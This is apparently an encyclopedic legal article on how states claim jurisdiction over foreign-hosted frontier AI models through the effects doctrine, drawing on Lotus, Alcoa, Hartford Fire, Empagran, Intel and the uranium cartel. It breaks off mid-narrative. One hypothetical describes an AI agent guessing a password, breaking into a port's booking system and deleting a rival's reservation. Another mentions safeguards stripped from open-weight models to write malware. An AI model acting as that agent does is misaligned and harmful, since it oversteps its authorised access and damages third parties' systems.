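# Output-based jurisdiction over frontier AI models trained and hosted abroad

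## What it means to regulate a model by where its output lands

Output-based jurisdiction is authority that a state claims over a developer or user of artificial intelligence (AI) in another country because people in the state's own territory use the AI's output or feel its effects. The European Union's AI Act claims this authority over certain foreign companies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", wording that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines.

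States make such claims because frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, come from very few places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Such a state cannot regulate the development of a frontier model, but it can use its market, its regional influence and its own rules to affect how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate about it. Below, "the regulating state" means the state where the output lands and which applies its law, and "the home state" means the state where the developer is based.

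### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. The usual definitions, set out in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021), come from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of American foreign relations law by the American Law Institute. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to them, mostly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance.

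Distance affects these powers very differently. A parliament can pass a law about safety tests at a laboratory abroad, and a court can hear a case about the laboratory without the defendant present. But searching the laboratory requires sending officers there. *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Li, 2022) explains that international law generally forbids this unless the other state consents, for instance by treaty.

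Fines are hard to classify, and Li describes two views of a fine on a foreigner. On the first, the fine is already enforcement, because its purpose is to make the foreigner obey. On the second, it is one more rule addressed to the foreigner, and enforcement begins only when the state seizes something, such as property within its borders. If the second view is right, a regulator may lawfully fine an AI company that has no office, staff or money in the country, but it will have nothing to seize. Much of the argument about regulating foreign AI developers is about this gap between the power to impose a fine and the ability to collect it.

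### The Lotus

The leading case on this kind of jurisdiction arose from a collision on the high seas. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople. Three days after the collision, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, whether Turkey had the right to prosecute him.

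The court's 1927 judgment distinguished between exercising power abroad and applying domestic law to acts abroad. A state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" without a rule that permits it, but it has wide discretion to apply its laws to acts abroad. France had argued that Turkey must point to a rule allowing it to prosecute. The court held instead that France had to point to a rule forbidding the prosecution, and the judges found none. The deaths had occurred on the Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, and courts in many countries already regarded an offence as committed within their own territory if its effects occurred there.

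According to France, the Turkish court in the *Lotus* case had relied on an article of the penal code about foreigners who harm Turks abroad. That article applied only if the police arrested the foreigner in Turkey. If the *Lotus* had been sailing to Marseille, Turkey could have made the same argument about the deaths on its ship, but it would not have had the accused foreigner in custody.

Serdy (2026) defends the *Lotus* judgment but concedes that it now meets near-universal disapproval. Serdy distinguishes two things that critics confuse: a broad principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, and a narrow rule about which states may prosecute after a collision. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reversed the narrow rule, leaving prosecution to the state whose flag the accused's ship flies or the accused's state of nationality. The judgment's reasoning about effects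 has lasted better. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that India and Italy shared jurisdiction over an incident in which Italian marines on an Italian merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen, and Serdy takes this as implied support for *Lotus*.

### What counts as a connection

In practice, states usually justify a claim of jurisdiction by pointing to some link with the conduct, rather than relying on the broad *Lotus* freedom alone. The modern test requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six accepted bases for making law.

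| Basis | What links the state to the conduct | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct takes place in the state | A robbery in its capital |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect in the state | Foreign companies harm competition in its markets |
| Nationality | The person acting is a national or resident | An American company bribes a foreign official |
| Harm to nationals | The victim is a national | Terrorists kill a citizen abroad |
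| Protection of the state | Conduct abroad targets its security or another fundamental interest | Counterfeiting, espionage |
| Universal crimes | The offence concerns every state | Piracy, genocide |

When a foreign company trains and runs a model abroad, the second row, the effects doctrine, matters most. Nationality mainly helps the home state. Protection of the state would suit a claim against someone who used a model to attack a government's networks, but it fits the model's supplier badly, since a company that sells to everyone is not targeting any particular government. Under the effects doctrine, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that has substantial effects in its territory. An older American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, extends the doctrine to conduct merely "intended to have" such effects, and courts have added their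 own conditions.

Nobody has said precisely how strong the connection must be. Ryngaert regrets that the Restatement (Fourth) did not define "genuine connection" more fully, and asks whether a payment between foreigners has such a connection to the United States merely because it clears through an American bank account. The same question would arise for an AI query that only passes through a country's cables.

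Courts faced this problem with websites long before chatbots. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, partly because those users could open yahoo.com as well as the French site. Li objects that if a country has jurisdiction over every site people can open there, it has jurisdiction over almost everything, because people can open most sites anywhere. Some laws therefore depend on whether the foreign company targeted the country's residents. This test is better but still shaky, because language used to be good evidence of targeting and automatic translation has weakened it. Language is also fairly weak evidence for a chatbot that answers in whatever language the user types.

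Several states can have a good claim to regulate the same conduct, and international law has no rule about whose claim comes first. The Restatement (Third) said each must weigh the others' interests; the Restatement (Fourth) dropped this as a legal duty because state practice did not support it. That leaves comity, the restraint a court or regulator shows out of respect for another state's laws and interests. The Restatement (Fourth), as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity*, calls comity "deference to foreign states that is not required by international law".

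Comity may lead a regulating state's judges to read their own statute narrowly to avoid interfering with foreign lawmakers. But it also leads courts to recognise foreign judgments, so the state may be able to collect money in the developer's home country if the courts there agree to enforce its judgment. In the Yahoo dispute, a federal trial court in California declared the French order unenforceable in the United States.

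### How a frontier model is made and reached

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, while software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review, reports that capability gains increasingly come from this stage.

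To use the finished model, someone loads the weights onto chips, which compute an answer to each request. This is called inference. Most frontier developers keep the weights private and host the model on servers they own or rent. Customers reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model without involving the developer. Either kind of model can also drive an agent, which is software that lets the model pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

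A single request can therefore involve several governments. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a user in one country sending a request to a provider headquartered in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth. A state that wants to regulate the model often has only the user within its borders. Ansari argues that, for much of the world, governments have effective leverage only at the stage when people use models.

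### Four routes into a country

The regulating state's leverage depends on how the output reaches its territory. In the hypothetical examples below, country A is the developer's home state and country B is the regulating state.

A developer in country A sells chatbot subscriptions, and a dental practice in country B buys one to write to its patients. B's officials can reach the dental practice and anything the developer keeps in B, such as a sales office, a bank account or rented servers. They can also give orders to the local companies that process the developer's payments or carry its traffic. The model's weights and the engineers stay in A. If the developer keeps nothing in B, the main thing B can take away is market access, or permission to sell there, which may be worth a great deal to the developer or very little.

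A developer that hosts its model can change it or cut off B's customers at any time, and the developer's home government can use that control too. After an American directive of June 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observed that an administrative order can withdraw a frontier model without notice from customers who use it through a commercial interface.

Suppose a developer in country A publishes a model's weights for free, and a hobbyist in country B downloads them, disables the model's safeguards and uses it to write malicious software on a home computer. B has full power over the hobbyist and the computer if its police can find them. That may be hard because, as Ansari notes, monitoring that depends on a commercial platform is less effective when the model runs on the user's own laptop. The developer may have no customers in B and may never learn that the hobbyist exists. Even a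 cooperative developer could not recall the file, and blocking the developer's website would not remove copies already in B. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models, such as content filters, as trivial to disable, and puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

A model's output can reach a country from abroad even if nobody there uses the model. Suppose a gang in country C subscribes to a model developed in country A and has it write thousands of fraudulent letters to pensioners in country B. B can reach the victims and can perhaps freeze a local account that receives the money, but arresting the gang is up to C, and the developer is in A.

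B is in a better position to regulate when someone in B ordered the output. If an employer in B hires a firm in C to rank job applicants with AI, B can at least regulate the employer. The AI Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union" to address this sort of arrangement. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) identifies a possible loophole, in which the firm puts a human decision-maker between the system and the client and can then dispute whether an AI produced what the client received.

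A freight company in country C tells an AI agent to find a berth at a busy port in country B. The agent guesses a password, enters the port's booking system and deletes a rival's reservation. The damaged server and its logs are in B, but the freight company, the developer and the data centre running the model are all outside it.

B's legal claim is about as strong as such claims can be, because the interference happened on a machine in its territory, much like an injury from a bullet fired across a border. The fact that nobody intended a break-in would probably matter little, at least under laws that punish the result. The *Lotus* judges considered a similar argument, that an unintended death cannot properly be located where the victim dies. They remarked that the law punishes manslaughter more for its effects than for the offender's intention, but left the point to Turkish law.

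B's engineers might be able to hack into the data centre and stop the agent themselves. State practice on such remote access is divided. Li compares police remotely accessing data on foreign servers to officers seizing a letter in another country, which would make it enforcement on foreign soil. On that view, B may lock the agent out of the port's system but must ask A or C to act against the agent itself.

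## Competition law: from Alcoa to Intel

The effects doctrine developed in competition (antitrust) law. Rival sellers who form a cartel to fix prices or limit supply can meet in Switzerland and raise prices in Chicago. If American law covered only agreements made in the United States, cartels would meet abroad. Li notes that one could see such law as exporting one country's ideal of competition, but it at least protected the domestic economy from an outside threat. A country harmed by a foreign AI model would defend its law in much the same way.

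The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade between the states or with foreign nations. Congress left open whether the Act applied to foreigners acting abroad. In a 1909 dispute about a banana plantation in Central America, the Supreme Court thought it did not, but later judges read that decision narrowly.

### Alcoa and the aluminium quotas

The turning point was a government suit against the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa. Too few Supreme Court justices could hear the appeal, so a federal appeals court in New York decided it. One part of the suit concerned Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company that took over Alcoa's foreign properties in 1928. In 1931 Limited joined French, German, Swiss and British producers in a cartel, which they ran through a Swiss company called the Alliance. Under the cartel's 1936 rules, a member that produced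 more than its quota paid a royalty, and the rate rose with the excess. The members agreed that aluminium shipped to the United States counted towards the quotas, so a member could owe a royalty on an extra ton sold to an American customer.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand treated it as settled that a state may punish foreigners for conduct abroad that has harmful consequences at home. He held that the Sherman Act applied to a foreign agreement if its parties had intended to affect American imports and had actually done so. Almost any limit on supply in Europe might have repercussions in America if the two traded with each other, so Hand assumed that Congress had not meant to cover foreign agreements that affected American trade by accident. For the sake of argument, he also excluded agreements that were meant to affect imports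 but failed to.

Intent was easy to prove, because the members had deliberately brought American imports into the quotas. An effect on imports was harder to prove. Average imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million between 1936 and early 1938, although they had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic production. Hand drew no conclusion from either trend. The court shifted the burden of proof to Limited, because the members had set out to reduce imports and knew their own business best. Limited lost because it had not shown that the plan had failed. This weakened the requirement of an actual effect, since a plaintiff who proved intent did not have to prove the effect as well.

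### Weighing the other country's interests

Hand's test did not require a judge to consider other countries' interests. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, added that requirement in a case brought by Timberlane, an American lumber company. Timberlane alleged that Bank of America and others had conspired to stop it from milling timber in Honduras and exporting it to the United States. Most of the conduct, and probably most of the economic damage, occurred in Honduras.

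In the opinion, which the online legal library Justia publishes, the judges asked three questions. Did the defendants affect American foreign trade, or mean to? Was the effect serious enough to violate the Sherman Act? And, as a matter of comity and fairness, should an American court take the case? For the last question they listed seven things to weigh:

- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy;
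- the nationality of the parties and where the companies were based;
- how far either state could expect to secure compliance;
- how the effects in the United States compared with those elsewhere;
- whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce;
- whether they could have foreseen the harm;
- how much of the conduct took place in the United States.

The compliance factor could work against a regulating state. A judge who gave it weight might dismiss a strong claim against a foreign AI developer because the developer had nothing in the country and could ignore the judgment.

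The Timberlane judges also distrusted the terms other courts had used. Nobody had settled how large a "substantial" effect had to be, or what separated a direct effect from an indirect one. Courts had had little need to, because most cases involved obvious offences. By May 1973 the Justice Department had filed about 248 antitrust cases about foreign trade and had not lost one for lack of jurisdiction over the conduct.

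Timberlane still lost under the balancing test. The trial court dismissed its claim again in 1983, and the appeals court affirmed in an opinion by Judge Sneed.

Congress had meanwhile tried to settle the test by statute, a task that McIntyre calls "deceptively simple" in *The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception*. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 excludes trade with foreign nations, other than imports, from the Sherman Act, but brings some of it back in if the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic trade, on imports or on an exporter in the United States. The effect must also be one that "gives rise to a claim" under the Sherman Act, in the text printed in the U.S. Code (2011). Because imports are outside the exclusion, a foreign cartel that sells directly to American customers is judged under the older case law instead.

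*Antitrust and International Commerce* traces the statute partly to the wish for a uniform test, but courts still disagree about what "direct" means. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that an effect is direct only if it is an immediate consequence of the defendant's conduct. An agreement had barred an Israeli company from selling long-lasting tomato seeds in North America, and the court thought the supposed loss to American shoppers depended on too many uncertain developments. In 2012 the Seventh Circuit required only a reasonably proximate causal link. Producers of potash, a fertiliser ingredient, had allegedly fixed prices in Brazil, China and India and then used them as a benchmark for American buyers.

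The Supreme Court took up comity in 1993, in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*. Nineteen state attorneys general accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to deny cover for certain American environmental policies and so drive those policies off the market. The reinsurers replied that their coordination was lawful in Britain. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* recounts, the trial judge applied the Timberlane factors and dismissed the case because of the conflict with English law and policy. The appeals court applied the same factors and reversed, finding that only this conflict favoured dismissal.

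The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead by five votes to four. Justice Souter wrote that the Sherman Act covers foreign conduct that was "meant to produce", and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. The Court rejected the reinsurers' comity argument because it found no "true conflict" between British and US law. British law allowed what they had done but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both.

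Justice Scalia, for the four dissenters, would have dismissed the claims. Scalia interpreted the Sherman Act in light of international law, relying on the Restatement (Third), which required states to exercise jurisdiction reasonably. The defendants were British and had acted mostly in Britain, which had a strong interest in regulating them. Scalia considered the American interest slight because Congress had partly exempted insurance from antitrust law. The Transnational Litigation Blog criticizes Scalia for quoting the Restatement selectively. The Restatement's first factor includes both where the activity happens and whether it has a substantial, direct and foreseeable effect in the regulating state, but the dissent omitted the part about effects. The criticism is fair, and the omission is also a reason to doubt that lists of factors constrain judges much.

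The majority's rule disadvantages a developer in a lightly regulated country. If the home state merely permits the release of a model, the developer can follow a stricter foreign law without breaking any law at home, so it cannot plead a true conflict.

### One cartel and two buyers

In the *Empagran* case, a cartel of mostly European manufacturers had fixed vitamin prices around the world. Penalties had reached $4 billion by June 2004, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Vitamin makers win round in antitrust case* (2004). Foreign buyers wanted to sue in the United States, where a successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times its loss.

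Suppose a vitamin costs $14 a kilo with the cartel and would cost $10 without it. A feed company in Iowa and a shrimp farm in Ecuador each buy 1,000 kilos from a local supplier, so each overpays by $4,000. The Iowa company can sue because the cartel raised prices in the United States and those prices caused its loss. It can recover $12,000, three times its loss.

The Supreme Court has held that, under the 1982 statute, the domestic effect must give rise to the claim of the person who is suing. The Ecuadorian farm fails that test because its loss came from the price in Ecuador. It would have overpaid by the same $4,000 if the cartel had never affected the American market. The farm would argue that it meets the words of the statute because the cartel's direct, substantial and foreseeable effect in the United States gave rise to "a claim", the Iowa company's. The Court rejected that reading,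 under which buyers everywhere could sue a worldwide cartel once anyone in the United States could.

The holding in the U.S. Supreme Court's *F. Hoffman-La Roche Ltd. et al. v. Empagran S. A. et al* (2004) is limited to foreign harm that is independent of the domestic harm. The foreign buyers could still argue that the cartel had to keep prices high in America to keep them high in Ecuador, since otherwise traders would buy in America and resell in Ecuador. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington rejected this argument because it required a closer causal link, and the buyers lost.

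Justice Breyer's opinion rested on respect for other governments. He asked why American law should replace the decisions of Canada, Britain or Japan about how to protect their own customers. He also dismissed case-by-case balancing as "too complex to prove workable" and drew a line according to where the injury occurred. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024), a post on the case's twentieth anniversary, sets out an objection by the legal scholar Ralf Michaels. The plaintiffs came from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine rather than the countries Breyer named, and had no effective remedies against cartels at home. The group was slightly more mixed, as the Las Vegas Sun also mentions an Australian pig business, but the objection seems right about the Ecuadorians.

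If an AI accident injured people in many countries, courts that followed *Empagran* would award compensation only to those injured in their own country and leave the rest to their own governments. Some of those governments would have no law on the subject, and others would have no power over the developer.

### When the home state orders the conduct

In 2005 two American buyers, Animal Science Products and Ranis, sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. BNN Bloomberg's *Supreme Court Backs Trump, Vitamin Purchasers in China Clash* describes the case as it stood in 2018. The sellers argued that Chinese law had compelled them to coordinate, and China's Ministry of Commerce told the trial court the same in its own brief. The judge rejected this defence, and in 2013 a jury set damages at about $54 million, which was trebled to about $162 million.

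The Second Circuit threw out the award in 2016, holding that an American court must accept a foreign government's interpretation of its own law if the interpretation is reasonable (Paul, Weiss 2018). The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in June 2018. It held that the government's statement deserves "respectful consideration", but that a court may look at other evidence and need not treat the statement as conclusive. Eichensehr (2019), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, points out that the ruling left significant questions about deference unresolved, including what respectful consideration is.

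The case went back to the Second Circuit, which dismissed the claims again in 2021, sixteen years after the suit began, but for different reasons. Two of the three judges weighed the ministry's statement against the other evidence, concluded that Chinese law had required the price-fixing, and ruled for the sellers on grounds of comity. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again, and the sellers who had not settled owed nothing.

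The Transnational Litigation Blog argues that the Second Circuit misread *Hartford Fire*. Under the test the blog proposes, a court would excuse a defendant only if foreign law compelled the conduct, the defendant was likely to suffer severe sanctions for refusing, and it had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The vitamin C sellers had not shown either of the last two conditions.

If the 2021 decision is right, a government can protect its companies in American courts by giving them orders that conflict with American law. Suppose a government forbade an AI laboratory to disclose how its model performed on safety tests. The laboratory could tell an American court that it could not obey both countries. If the court checked this claim and found it true, the laboratory might avoid liability. Regulators and courts in other countries could be stricter.

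### Europe's route to the effects doctrine

European judges were slower to rely openly on effects, and at first looked for something the foreign company had done in Europe. In 1969 the European Commission, which enforces European competition law, fined ten dye manufacturers for coordinated price rises. One of them, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), was British, and Britain had not yet joined the European Community. The advocate general, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, recommended an effects test. The judges avoided the issue in their 1972 judgment, known as *Dyestuffs*. ICI controlled subsidiaries in the Community and had directed them to charge the higher prices. The court treated parent and subsidiaries as a single business, and so held that ICI itself had acted inside the Community.

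The *Wood Pulp* case of 1988 established that European competition law could reach foreign companies without European subsidiaries. Producers in Finland, Sweden, Canada, the United States and elsewhere outside the Community had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The court held that jurisdiction depended on where an agreement was implemented, not where it was made, because companies could otherwise escape the law by choosing where to meet. Selling in Europe at the agreed prices counted as implementation, whether or not the producers used a local subsidiary, agent or branch. In 1993 the court found that the parallel prices did not prove an agreement, and it annulled most of the Commission's decision.

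The implementation test works well when foreign suppliers sell to Europe, but less well when they agree to stop selling there, because they then arguably do nothing in Europe.

*Gencor* (1999) concerned a planned merger of two groups' platinum businesses in South Africa, where the competition authority had not objected. The Commission blocked the deal because it would have left two suppliers dominating the world market. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld the decision because an immediate and substantial effect in the Community was foreseeable. Merger control depends on predicting harm before it happens, and no one had yet raised prices.

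The EU's top court first endorsed this "qualified effects" test in 2017, in a case about the American chip maker Intel (Competition Bulletin, 2017). The Commission had found that between 2002 and 2007 Intel gave computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or almost all of their x86 processors, the standard type for PCs, from Intel. It also found that Intel had paid manufacturers to delay, cancel or restrict products containing chips from its rival AMD, a practice lawyers call "naked restrictions". The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009.

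Intel disputed the Commission's jurisdiction over its 2006 and 2007 agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer manufacturer. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017), Intel argued that it was an American company that had made the chips in Taiwan, sold them outside the EU and agreed the terms in China. It cited *InnoLux*, a 2014 case in which the General Court considered the link with the European market too weak if a company first sells components outside Europe to an unrelated buyer. Intel also argued that the Lenovo agreements affected few products.

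In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Intel's challenge to the Commission's jurisdiction over its agreements with Lenovo. EU competition law applies if conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and probable effects are enough to establish foreseeability. The court found the effect immediate because Intel wanted to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including Europe. To decide whether the effect was substantial, it looked at Intel's whole strategy of keeping AMD out of the most important sales channels. Had it examined the Lenovo agreements alone, a company could have avoided EU jurisdiction by dividing a worldwide plan into parts that each seemed too small to matter.

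In *Intel Corporation Inc. v European Commission*, Advocate General Wahl (2016) had accepted an effects test but advised that the lower court had not properly established jurisdiction over the Lenovo agreements. The law firm Linklaters (2017) read the judgment as setting a very low threshold for jurisdiction. That reading seems right for a company with one deliberate plan to exclude a rival, but less obviously right for conduct that isn't part of such a plan.

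Intel lost on jurisdiction but won most of the rest of the case. The 2017 judgment sent the case back to the General Court, which annulled much of the Commission's decision in 2022, and the Commission lost its appeal in 2024. By then it had issued a new decision, confined to the naked restrictions involving HP, Acer and Lenovo, with a fine of €376.4 million. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court upheld the new decision on 10 December 2025 but cut the fine to €237.1 million, partly because the restrictions had affected relatively few computers. The reduced fine was less than a quarter of the one imposed sixteen years earlier. The Commission did not have to prove its jurisdiction a second time.

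### Why companies paid

Most of these defendants had a business presence in the regulating state. In July 2005 the Commission inspected Intel sites in at least four European countries, including Germany and Britain, and visited some of the company's customers, so it could collect those documents without sending anyone to California. Intel also had a large European business to protect, as Google does. Euronews' *EU Court of Justice upholds Google’s record €4.1 billion fine* (2026) reports that the court upheld the fine in July 2026. Companies with large European businesses may fight for a decade, but it makes little sense for them to refuse to pay once they have lost.

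Cartels are secret, so the authorities also needed evidence from insiders. Under the American leniency programme, the first member to confess and cooperate can avoid prosecution, and the Commission offers immunity from fines on similar terms. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. In the vitamin cartel, the French company Rhône-Poulenc went to the American authorities and escaped punishment there. In 1999 the Swiss company Roche agreed to pay $500 million and the German company BASF $225 million.

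Leniency also explains why the American government sided with the vitamin makers in its *Empagran* brief, reproduced on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* page. The government feared that companies would stop confessing if doing so exposed them to triple-damages claims from buyers all over the world.

American prosecutors can also seek prison sentences for individuals. Switzerland does not extradite its citizens against their will, but two Swiss executives from Roche went to the United States, pleaded guilty and served a few months each. Had they stayed away, they would have risked arrest on any foreign trip.

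Extraditions for price-fixing have been rare, and the best-known cases show why:

- **Ian Norris**, former chief executive of the British company Morgan Crucible, fought a request from the United States. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused extradition for price-fixing because the conduct, by itself, had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Britain extradited Norris in 2010 on charges of obstructing the investigation, and an American court imposed eighteen months in prison.
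- **Romano Pisciotti**, an Italian who had sold marine hoses for loading oil tankers, was changing planes in Frankfurt in 2013 when German police made the arrest. Germany does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, but it extradited Pisciotti in 2014. This was the first contested extradition on an antitrust charge that the Justice Department had won. The sentence was two years.
- **Maria Christina Ullings**, a Dutch air-cargo executive, had been under indictment since 2010 when Italian police made an arrest in Sicily in 2019. Italy extradited Ullings the following January, and the sentence was fourteen months.

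Pisciotti and Ullings might have remained free if they had not left their home countries. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This rule helped Norris, and it would also protect an AI executive whose home state had not criminalised the same safety failure.

Authorities also help one another. Under a 1991 agreement, the United States and the European Commission notify each other of cases and exchange information, and either can ask the other to act against conduct in the other's territory. Neither side has to hand over confidential evidence, so investigators often ask companies to waive confidentiality. A 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia goes further by allowing each country to gather evidence for the other. Such cooperation took time to build, and some governments retaliated against early American antitrust cases.

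Only some of this would carry over to AI. An office or bank account in the country is as useful against an AI company as against a dye maker. Leniency is less promising because it depends on several guilty companies that can report one another. A laboratory that skips a safety test on its own has no accomplice to report it, although an employee might.

### Applying the test to an AI output

Competition law would need little change. If landlords in one country agree to let a foreign AI model set their rents and the model keeps rents high, the effect is on local prices, so the location of the servers hardly matters. A harder case would be a safety law that forbids the supply of dangerously unsafe models and applies to any foreign developer whose model has a "direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the country.

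Directness is easiest to show if the developer runs the model itself and sells access. For example, a customer in the country might buy access and burn down their house by following the model's faulty instructions for wiring a heater. In the terms of *Wood Pulp*, the developer would have carried out its business in the country. An American court might treat the sale as an import and not apply the 1982 test.

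The causal link to the developer weakens when the harm depends on someone else's decision. A customer who obtains malicious software from a chatbot and uses it against a hospital has committed a separate crime. If a direct effect must be an immediate consequence of the developer's conduct, the customer's choice probably makes the effect indirect. Under the looser Chicago test, a court could still find the connection close enough, especially if the developer's safeguards against such requests had failed.

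Many products also contain another company's model. An app maker in one country may build a foreign model into an app and sell it in a second country. The model's developer is then in roughly the same position as Intel was in relation to Lenovo. But Intel offered money to influence which notebooks reached the shops, whereas a developer that charges app makers by usage may neither know nor care where the users are. The *InnoLux* argument that failed for Intel would therefore be stronger for the developer. With open-weight models, there may be several more steps between the developer and the user, taken by people the developer has never dealt with.

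It is hard to decide whether a chatbot's effect on a country is substantial, because a single answer seldom has a substantial effect but millions of answers together may. A regulator could cite *Intel* and add up the effects of all the answers, since the developer supplies the same model everywhere under one set of policies. The developer would reply that the *Intel* judges were adding up parts of a single plan to exclude a rival, and that selling a general-purpose product is not such a plan.

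Rare disasters fit the effects test even less well. Suppose a model had one chance in ten thousand each year of helping someone kill 50,000 people in the country. That averages five deaths a year, but almost every year would have none. The *Intel* judges relied on probable effects, so the regulator would have to argue that exposure to the risk is itself the effect, as it is for people who live below an unsafe dam. *Gencor* helps the regulator a little, because the Commission was able to act on a forecast in that case. But that forecast concerned a market with known suppliers and sales figures, and forecasts of how people will misuse a new model are much less settled.

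Foreseeability may be too easy to prove. Frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, so they could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. They could still dispute the details, since a particular break-in by an AI agent may be unexpected even if the developer knew that agents sometimes break into things. But if a model is available worldwide, some harm is foreseeable in almost every country, so the requirement excludes very few claims.

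Hand's intent requirement would exclude more. AI developers rarely want their models to cause harm, so most harm would resemble the accidental repercussions that Hand left outside the Sherman Act. A regulator also could not use Hand's shortcut on proof, which depended on the cartel's deliberate decision to include American imports. Developers do usually intend to sell their models. A state therefore has a stronger claim to jurisdiction if it ties its rule to the sale, for example by requiring safety tests for any model offered to customers in its territory, than if it claims authority over a developer merely because the developer's model eventually caused harm there.

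## The uranium cartel and the laws that forbid obedience

A government that objects to a foreign law can pass a blocking statute, which makes it an offence for its own companies to obey that law. Ontario and Britain had early versions by the mid-1960s, directed at American antitrust investigators, and a dispute over uranium in the 1970s led to several more.

### Westinghouse runs short

Between 1966 and 1974 the American reactor maker Westinghouse agreed to supply electricity companies with 79 million pounds of uranium, at prices that rose only with the cost of living. The market price rose from $6 a pound in 1973 to $41 in 1976, according to *Rio Tinto-Zinc Corporation v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1978), a case note in an Australian law review. Westinghouse had only about 15 million pounds available, and would have lost more than $2 billion by buying the other 64 million at $41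 and selling them for roughly $6. In September 1975 it told its customers it could not deliver, and sixteen of them sued.

Westinghouse replied that a cartel of producers and governments had driven up the price of uranium and made the contracts impracticable. It had no proof until September 1976, when the environmental group Friends of the Earth sent it copies of documents implicating the British mining group Rio Tinto-Zinc (RTZ). The next month, Westinghouse filed suit in Chicago against 29 uranium producers for about $6 billion, three times what its customers were claiming.

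The producers' governments saw the cartel as self-defence. The United States had effectively closed its reactors to foreign uranium in the 1960s, and Canada, Australia, South Africa and France had encouraged their mining companies to divide the rest of the market. In 1976 Canada and Australia introduced rules to keep documents about the cartel from leaving the country.

### The Lords refuse the evidence

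Westinghouse also needed evidence from London for its defence against the electricity companies in Virginia. An American judge cannot summon witnesses from England, so the judge in Virginia sent the High Court letters rogatory, which are formal requests for another court's help in taking evidence. English law allowed such help for a civil trial if the request named particular documents and was not a general search for evidence.

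In June 1977 seven RTZ witnesses refused to answer questions at the American embassy in London, citing the right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to incriminate themselves. The companies claimed a similar privilege under English law because their documents might lead the European Commission to fine them. The US Justice Department then announced that it wanted the testimony for a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, and obtained an order compelling the witnesses to testify in return for immunity.

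This intervention led the House of Lords to cancel the English orders on 1 December 1977, in *Rio Tinto Zinc Corporation v Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1977). Most of the judges thought Westinghouse's request had been acceptable once the lower courts had narrowed it to named documents and people. But American prosecutors were now using a civil trial procedure to pursue a criminal investigation in which they had charged nobody. The Lords also accepted the Attorney General's view that such investigations of British companies infringed British sovereignty.

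Letters rogatory would be even more limited for a foreign AI regulator. Courts use them to collect evidence for a trial, whereas a regulator usually wants a developer's documents to find out whether anything is wrong.

### Default in Chicago

Nine foreign producers never appeared in the Chicago case to defend themselves, so in January 1979 the judge entered a default judgment holding them liable. Some of them owned American subsidiaries, and Westinghouse obtained an order requiring them to give the court twenty days' notice before moving more than $10,000 out of the United States.

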